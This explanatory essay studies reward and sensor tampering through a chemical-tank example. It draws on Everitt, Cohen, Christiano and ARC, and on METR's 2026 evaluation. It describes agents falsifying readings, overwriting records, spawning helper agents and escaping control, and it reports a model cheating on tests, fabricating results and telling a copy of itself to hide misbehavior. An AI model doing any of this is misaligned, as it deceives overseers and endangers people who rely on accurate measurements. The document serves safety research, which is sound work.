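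A belief-based planner at the tank would be in the same position if its only instrument were a transmitter that the factory had calibrated to read 5 bar too low. At 9 bar, the transmitter would read 4 bar. The planner would believe the reading and keep the tank at 9 bar while trying to keep it at 4.

Better data can bring the agent's average regret to zero over time, according to Theorem 20 in the same paper. The result depends on the conditions of Theorem 19, which require a safe viewpoint on each state or enough separate ones. These conditions do not help an agent that keeps maximising the reward its channel delivers, since it would still prefer a corrupt state that gave more reward.

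Redundant and well-placed sensors are therefore still useful with a belief-based objective. A second transmitter is an obstacle for the planner that scores readings but a source of information for the planner that scores beliefs. With the second planner, designers can concentrate on protecting the transmitter from accidents and outsiders. The planner even has a reason to help, because losing the transmitter would lower its score by 0.26. If it could have a blocked pipe cleared for an effort of 0.1, it would do so. It might also try to delay a technician who wanted to remove the transmitter for service, which could be a problem when the service was necessary.

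### Guardrails that read a learned state

LeCun's guardrails appear to be belief-based, because they score an estimated state instead of a raw reading. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* gives a similar role to a fixed "intrinsic cost" module, which reads the estimated present state or a predicted future one. This design meets only part of Everitt and colleagues' requirements, because the state must also contain the relevant fact and the cost module must read it correctly.

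*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey, describes a world model's internal state as a statistic learned from history that need not equal the physical state. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, the tank loses 0.15 cubic metres a minute at 4 bar with the outlet fully open, and also at 9 bar with the outlet partly closed. A model that had learned only to predict how fast the tank drains could represent both situations the same way, and no guardrail could then distinguish them.

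Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, emphasises the difficulty of reading the state correctly. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that LeCun's paper does not explain how to write the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests, among other things, that a robot could find it pleasant to perceive joy in nearby people. Byrnes supposes that engineers would implement this by having people label video frames, training a neural network on the labels and freezing the network inside the cost module. The robot might then discover that films with certain odd textures get extremely high scores. Such films would be *adversarial examples*, inputs that make a neural network give a badly wrong answer, and the network they fool would be part of the robot's own cost module.

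A reader replied that the module receives the world model's internal variables, not raw images. Byrnes agreed that this might shrink the problem but not that it would remove it. The network would still have to evaluate states unlike any in its training data, and the robot's own search would tend to find the ones it evaluated wrongly. People would also have to label internal states they might not understand. He also asked how a cost that never changes could still work when its input variables change as the world model learns. This is the same problem as with the two models that represent one belief with different numbers. Another reader suggested making the world model learn slowly enough for the people and the other modules to keep up.

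Pressure is much easier to label than joy, because engineers could run the tank at known pressures and train a small network to read the pressure from the world model's internal state. But if they took the labels from the transmitter while its isolation valve was closed, the network would learn to predict the transmitter's reading instead of the pressure. A belief-based guardrail that used this network would in effect constrain the predicted reading. Even with correct labels, the planner could find a state in which the pressure was 9 bar but the network read it as 4 bar.

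LeCun presented objective-driven AI in 2024 as a route to systems that are "steerable and safe". Replying to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that AI systems should have goals and that, by construction, the system must "abide by the safety guardrail constraints" (quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, 2026). This addresses Bengio's argument but not Byrnes's. The planner may be unable to choose a plan that violates a guardrail in its own predictions, but that guarantees a safe tank only if the predictions and the guardrail's interpretation of them are correct.

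Another response to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, partly defends LeCun's architecture and proposes an additional module to correct its plans. It concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could tamper with everything, including the supposedly immutable cost, which would violate the condition that the reward function stays fixed.

### Plans that fool the world model

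A mistake in its world model can also give a planner a low predicted cost, even when every sensor works. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in simulated navigation and robotics tasks. They used three published world models that predict future states in a neural network's internal representation. One of them, LeWM, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture that LeCun helped develop.

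The main planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. The cost measures how far the predicted final state is from a goal image. After 30 rounds, the planner returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round of planning on 148 problems. The share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the planner was replacing plans that worked with plans that scored better only in the world model.

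This happens because a plan with a low predicted cost may be good, or the model may have underestimated its cost. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans was also present in their true costs. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the planner was selecting mostly for model error.

The researchers propose using these runs to test a planner. Of the problems that the plan from at least one round would have solved, they measure the share that the final plan fails, which they call the *adversarial rate*. They tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The rate was between 14% and 68% in the seven shown in the table, and at most 8% in the other six. MPPI is another widely used planner that samples many action sequences.

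| Task | Planner and world model | Problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
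| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |

None of these planners tampered with a sensor. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Θ stayed within its intended range, and the camera would have shown the failure correctly once the agent had acted. The error was in the predicted state, which is what a belief-based objective scores. The cost function in these experiments measured progress towards a goal, not safety, but a guardrail that used the same predicted states would be subject to the same errors. The third planner at the tank could reject every plan to falsify the transmitter and still choose an unusual sequence of valve movements because its world model wrongly predicted that they would lead to 4 bar.

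Tian and colleagues tested whether various measures could separate the failing plans from the successful ones, where random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The model's predicted cost did little better than guessing, scoring 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. No measure they tried scored above 0.63 on either task. Limiting actions to the range in the training data lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where most of the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

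On Wall, the researchers traced the failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far actions would move the agent. When they retrained it on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5% and its success rose from 39% to 82%. Accurate measurements during training thus reduced a failure that seals or spare sensors could not have prevented during planning.

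They also offer a repair that does not require correcting the data. A small network learns to infer which actions led from one state to the next. The planner applies it to the states predicted for each candidate plan and adds a penalty if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. At the tank, a plan might open the nitrogen valve wide while the predicted states showed a steady 4 bar. The network would infer a modest opening from those states, and the planner would penalize the plan for the mismatch.

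The published world models predict one state for every five actions, and two states do not determine the five actions between them, so the network infers only the sum of those actions. With this *round-trip check*, CEM's success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% and its adversarial rate fell to 10%. Planning time increased by at most 3.1% across the tasks measured. The check raised success in all seven combinations in the table, significantly in five. It brought no significant gain where the adversarial rate was already low, and in one such case success was 52% with the check and 67% without it. It would also do little against the first planner's plan to close the isolation valve, because the world model predicts the result of that plan correctly.

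Replanning every few actions lets an agent recover from some bad plans. Under the published procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan even without the check. But if a tank bursts during the first plan, a second plan can't help. The test for the adversarial rate also requires carrying out many plans that may fail, so the tank's designers would have to run the test in a simulator, and the result would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the tank.

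## Whether sensor defenses hold against a more capable planner

The thresholds worked out for the tank apply to a planner of fixed ability. But a plant may keep its instruments for twenty years and replace its planning software many times in that period. Each new planner may predict more accurately, compare more plans and find tricks that its predecessor missed. A defense that deters the present planner could therefore fail against the next one, even if the gauges and seals are unchanged.

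### The argument that hardening only buys time

Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen eventually to any defense that works by making tampering difficult. Their argument has three premises.

1. The planner carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost.
2. Some plan within its reach makes every reading look good.
3. As planners become more capable, that plan comes to cost less than honest success.

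If all three are true, a sufficiently capable planner will tamper no matter how much the sensors are hardened. Suppose the designers raise the effort of tampering with the tank to 16, against a gain of 2, and each generation of planner needs half the effort of the one before. The fourth generation needs an effort of 2, equal to the gain, so it leaves the gauges alone. The fifth needs only 1 and tampers unless the risk of detection deters it. Doubling the original effort to 32 would delay this by one generation.

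Everitt and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely. In 2021 they thought that most reinforcement learning agents weren't capable of serious tampering, and they expected it to become more common as agents improved. They offer no measurements, but point out that people can easily see how such exploits would raise the reward, so nothing in principle stops a future learning system from seeing it too.

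Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a related conclusion about an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose the tank's designers send such an agent a high reward whenever the pressure reading is safe. The agent can explain its rewards by the pressure or by the number that reaches the reward computer. As long as the number is accurate, every observation fits both explanations. If the agent makes the pressure and the number differ, for instance by closing the isolation valve for a minute, it finds that the reward follows the number. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has a reason to take control of the number.

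Michael Cohen restated the six assumptions behind this argument in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The last column lists ways each assumption might fail, most of which he discusses.

| Assumption | At the tank | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of the idea that only the number matters | It does well without ever asking where its reward comes from |
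| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them | It runs a test when the answer is worth the trouble | It plans pessimistically, or stays close to human behavior |
| It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended explanation | It takes both explanations seriously | It has only ever seen a simple simulated world |
| Testing the explanations is cheap | Closing the valve briefly costs little | It looks only a short time ahead, or has stopped learning |
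| If no theory rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Some way to control the number exists | Physical containment rules it out |
| A capable agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible | The operators cannot stop it | No agent ever becomes that capable |

Cohen thought these failures were unlikely to protect everyone. Even using numbers he had deliberately biased towards optimism, he gave a 10% chance that at least one assumption would fail for every dangerously advanced agent whose developers took no care to avoid the assumptions. His personal estimate concerns agents capable of taking over the world, not controllers of chemical tanks.

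Unlike Cohen's agent, a planner with a hardwired safety cost does not have to work out what its goal is, so the argument no longer needs the assumptions about weighing the value of learning, about bias and about tests that require little sacrifice. If the cost depends on predicted readings, the argument needs only that a way to manipulate the readings exists, that the planner can think of it and that nobody can prevent it.

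Scoring the planner's beliefs would block this shortcut, but Cohen rejects that remedy, arguing that it works only in a known environment, for which people would have to write a perfect world model by hand. That seems to overstate the requirement, because Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model. But they require the reward function to interpret the model's beliefs correctly, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that for a complicated learned model.

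### Planners that do not take the best plan

The premise that a planner carries out its top-ranked plan holds only if designers build it that way. A *quantilizer* instead ranks candidate plans and picks at random from the best few per cent. Suppose only one of 10,000 candidate plans tampers with the gauges, and that plan ranks first. A maximising planner always picks it, while a quantilizer that draws from the best 1%, or 100 plans, picks it one time in 100.

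At 20 batches a day, that would still mean tampering about once every five days. Drawing from the best 10% would reduce it to once every 50 days, but the average batch would drain more slowly. The protection also depends on the candidates resembling what human operators do, which keeps tampering plans rare. If a more capable planner proposes its own candidates and 50 of the 10,000 tamper successfully, half of the best 1% could be tampering plans.

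Cohen accepts that quantilizers and pessimistic agents can escape his argument, but worries that quantilizers may severely limit what a system can achieve. He also expects that tying agents to human behavior will become much less useful once agents generally outperform humans. If so, safer planners would be possible but would compete with planners that get more done. These exceptions show that the argument's conclusion is not inevitable, but they give less reason to expect that developers will avoid the problem by chance.

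Suboptimal agents don't always tamper less, either. Metoyer's learning agents kept pressing the reset button where an ideal agent would have pressed it only once.

### Limits that capability does not remove

A more capable planner cannot turn a handwheel that has no motor, and it cannot feasibly forge a signature without the private key. If its only outputs are commands to two valves, better predictions may help it use those valves more effectively, but they do not let it control a third. The premise that some plan can falsify every reading therefore depends on what the planner can control as well as on its intelligence. Cohen's fifth assumption includes this condition by referring to an agent with enough options.

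Cohen has designed a system intended to make the premise false. In his Boxed Myopic AI, the system and a human operator stay sealed in a room for the length of a task, and the system optimizes only for rewards during that task. Tripwires end the task if anything threatens the seal. He thinks such a box could quite likely work, and that designers could give theoretical arguments that the system cannot interfere with its reward. But he does not expect many developers to make the effort unless regulation requires it.

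An agent can sometimes do more with harmless-looking controls than their designers realise. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. Someone listing the uses of a game controller would probably not have included reprogramming the game. The burst of cold nitrogen that freezes the gauges' pipes is a similar case.

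Operators could try to block such routes by having a person approve every action. Cohen argues that this adds almost no safety against a dangerously advanced agent, because any plan for gaining control already had to avoid looking suspicious. That argument is persuasive for the nitrogen burst, which resembles ordinary operation, but less so for closing an isolation valve mid-batch, which most technicians would question.

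The physical and cryptographic limits therefore protect sensors well when the planner is a narrow controller in a closed plant. They weaken as operators connect the planner to networks, maintenance systems and other software. Operators have more reason to add these connections when the planner is more capable, because it can make better use of them.

### When honest work gets easier too

Greater capability can make honest work easier as well as tampering. No general law determines which gets easier faster, so the premise that tampering eventually becomes the easier option may not hold.

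When the tank's pressure limit and liquid are fixed, running at 4 bar drains only 4 cubic metres in the planning window, however capable the planner is. The gain from corrupting the sensor therefore stays at 2 cubic metres, while the effort required falls as planners improve. Suppose instead that each new generation of planner finds a better way to warm the liquid, so that it flows more easily at any pressure. Running at 9 bar is still 50% faster, up to the 9 cubic metres that the tank holds.

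| Planner generation | Drained at 4 bar (m³) | Drained at 9 bar (m³) | G | Effort of tampering | Does undetected tampering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.25 | No |

The gain rises at first because a planner that drains faster benefits more from the extra pressure. It then falls to zero, as it did with a 60-minute planning window. Tampering is worthwhile for three generations in between. If the designers had made tampering four times as hard at the start, the effort would have exceeded the gain in every generation, so hardening would have been enough here even though it only provides a delay.

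The objection depends on the task staying the same. If a planner can easily empty the tank, the plant's operators will probably give it a larger tank or a tighter schedule, and the gain then returns. The objection is sound for tasks with a natural finishing point, but weak where operators keep raising their demands to match what the newest planner can do.

### Making tampering harder than the task

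Designers can also try to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. Paul Christiano argues for this in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* People could deploy many redundant sensors, study how someone could compromise them, and pay teams to try. He notes that it would be hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace.

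Defenders have some advantages against a more capable planner. They can use AI systems themselves to design sensors and look for weaknesses in them. They only need to determine whether a particular set of actions and readings might result from tampering, not build a sensor that reliably reports the truth. In making that judgment, they can apply a very conservative standard and reject any plan with an oddity that could have been avoided. Many frightening forms of tampering also involve creating a new agent to do the job, such as a program that runs outside the planner, and supervisors can watch for this.

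Christiano thinks it very plausible that people working with AI systems could harden sensors enough, though he says this probably requires substantial further assumptions about how AI develops. Cohen is much more pessimistic about having AI systems supervise one another, arguing that this does not make a reinforcement learner safe if it would be dangerous by itself.

The disagreement depends partly on what the helpers gain from false readings. An AI inspector rewarded when the gauges look normal has the same incentive as the planner to falsify the readings. An AI rewarded for demonstrating tricks on a spare tank, where engineers can check the pressure with their own gauge, has less opportunity to cheat. Its list of tricks will still be incomplete, and the planner needs only one trick that isn't on it. But the operators can shut the valve when they are in doubt, so the list doesn't need to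 be as complete.

One of Christiano's two worries about this approach is that it depends on what a planner's world model takes a "sensor reading" to be. Suppose the safety cost uses the pressure history in the plant's database. In all the training records, the database value equals the transmitter's signal, so a model could fit the data equally well by learning to predict either one. If it learned to predict the database's final contents, a plan could run the tank at 9 bar, overwrite the history that night and have no safety cost. Adding gauges would not help if they all wrote to the same database. Christiano applies this to a successful AI takeover, after which the AI systems could erase whatever the sensors had recorded. He expects real cases to involve deeper ambiguities than the definition of a sensor.

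Christiano's other worry is that even if hardening works, the most capable systems in the world would still "want" to tamper, as he puts it, and only the balance of physical power would prevent them. In the tank example, the agent would be deterred but G would still be 2, so a power cut that disables a camera, or a contractor who leaves a cabinet open, could be enough to make tampering worthwhile. A belief-based planner that loses by tampering has no reason to use the open cabinet. Christiano describes his worry as a vague unease that a careful study of the risks might relieve, though he does not find the direction appealing.

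### Long success followed by sudden failure

Christiano also warns that repeatedly improving and hardening the measurements can produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly and catastrophically disempower humanity. This can happen because operators can repair only the weaknesses they find.

Suppose there are four ways to falsify the tank's pressure, each with a gain of 2. Three of them take efforts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and leave traces. The fourth takes an effort of 6 and falsifies every instrument that the operators use, so it leaves no traces. The planner starts with the way that takes the least effort, and the operators find and block it. The same happens with the next two. After the third repair, the only way left takes more effort than it gains, so the planner doesn't use it and the plant runs safely.

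If each new generation of planner halves the remaining effort, that effort falls from 6 to 3 and then to 1.5. Meanwhile, the operators see a clean record and may reasonably conclude that the repairs have worked. Two generations after the last repair, the planner starts using the fourth trick in every batch. The trick keeps the record clean by falsifying it, so the operators don't find out until the tank bursts.

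The repairs removed only the tricks that the operators could detect, so the one they could not detect remained. A long run without incidents is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially if the plant changed planners during that time.

Real failures may be less abrupt. A planner with a mediocre world model would probably misjudge the fourth trick a few times before it succeeded, and somebody would notice the inconsistent readings. Because plants differ, the trick might also become worthwhile at one years before the others. These warnings become less likely as planners improve.

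### Accidental and deliberate tampering

ARC also considers the more modest aim of hardening sensors enough that a system would almost never tamper with them unless it was specifically aiming to. A designer would not then have to show that tampering is harder than the task.

If falsifying the gauges takes a specific sequence of 20 valve commands, with six possible settings for each, a random sequence has about one chance in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ of being right. A planner that tried 200,000 random sequences a day would need about 50 million years, on average, to find the right one. The reset button in Metoyer's experiments is far easier to find by random search.

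Because a planner doesn't search at random, it might find the 20 commands in an afternoon by working backwards from the reading it needs. But such a search might be detectable. If some part of the system proposes tampering plans far more often than chance would, that part may be processing them differently from plans that don't involve tampering, and people could look for the difference.

Christiano considers this second step the main obstacle. A system that proposes sensible plans of any kind will raise the odds of successful tampering along with the odds of doing the job. It might propose both without distinguishing between them, just as a world model might predict good readings without distinguishing why they are good. Building another agent to do the tampering also always works in principle, and because that plan is short, a system is more likely to stumble on it. Christiano answers that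 the new agent would have to tamper deliberately, so the difference between tampering and doing the job might be detectable in that agent.

### Telling honest and false predictions apart

ARC hopes to avoid a contest between sensor hardening and more capable planners by examining the world model itself. A model may predict a reading of 4 bar because the pressure will be 4 bar, or because a closed valve will hold the gauge at 4. The approach depends on whether there is always an efficient way to tell which mechanism is responsible for the prediction. If there is, operators could reject plans that look good only because of tampering, however well the tampering worked on the gauges.

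Christiano uses an old test for prime numbers to illustrate how this could fail. To test a number n, one raises a smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and almost all other numbers fail. For example, 2¹⁵ divided by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2, so 15 is not prime.

A few numbers pass the test although they are not prime. The smallest of these *Carmichael numbers* is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every choice of a because, by coincidence, subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass the same test for different reasons.

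This hardly matters when numbers are tested at random, because there are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. But it matters a great deal when the search also requires another property. For example, no prime above 17 is divisible by 17, so a search for a number above 17 that passes the test and is divisible by 17 returns 561. Similarly, the tank's planner looks for a plan that keeps the reading at 4 bar and drains 6 cubic metres, and no plan can do both without corrupting the reading.

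Mathematicians found better tests for prime numbers. One uses the fact that if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Since 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, 561 cannot be prime. The better tests resemble the old one, but there is no obvious automatic way to derive them from it, and people knew the old test for many years before they had a reliable one. A training process might likewise produce a world model that predicts readings perfectly without producing any method for recognising false ones.

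Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms could not be told apart efficiently. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that they can always be told apart efficiently is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim is very ambitious because it covers all possible computations, and the lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "different mechanisms" exactly.

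If the claim is false, training a model to answer honestly would not solve the problem, because the model could not learn to recognise tampering however strongly the training rewarded it. Studying the model's internals would face the same difficulty, so hardening the sensors would be one of the few remaining options. Christiano adds that even then the problem might stay manageable for a long time, possibly until systems are well beyond human ability.

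ARC has since moved away from the question. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer gave his own view of ARC's current agenda, listing the detection of good results that come about for the wrong reasons as an optional part that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

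The main effort now goes into estimating how a neural network behaves by analysing its weights, without running it on many examples. The aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of one simple type of network with less computation than sampling. The method works for networks with typical random weights, but trained networks have structure that makes them untypical, and Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to account for such structure. This work could eventually help with sensor tampering, but an engineer designing a plant today cannot use it.

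### Evidence from models in 2026

Nobody has tested increasingly capable planners against the same hardened sensors, which is the experiment that would settle the question. The nearest evidence comes from language models that can cheat on software tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same software setup. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

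METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
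| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Still, counting the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by more than 20, which suggests that cheating often worked on tasks where honest work would have failed. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. These results fit the premise that falsifying the measure can become easier than succeeding honestly, at least where the tasks are hard and the tests are easy to reach.

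The evidence does not show that cheating simply grows with capability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol cheated at a record rate, but its capability result of 11.3 hours was about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. Capable models also differed widely in how much they cheated in Ozer and Nti's programming tests. METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect the rate. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but whether it uses them seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions.

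Some cheating also goes undetected. OpenAI acknowledges in documentation quoted by R&D World that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found it reassuring that the faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. It said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

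METR's concern is the same as the problem with the tank's clean record. To resolve it, testers would need cases where they know the right answer from a source the model cannot influence.

How long hardening will help is also uncertain. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads ARC, thinks that fixing exploits and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, which is relevant to weighing his views on the company's risks.

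A few generations of planners could pass quickly. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cites OpenAI's prediction that AI systems might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. If AI research were automated, new planners could arrive much faster than a plant can test and replace its instruments, so a defense designed to last five generations might not last until the next scheduled maintenance.
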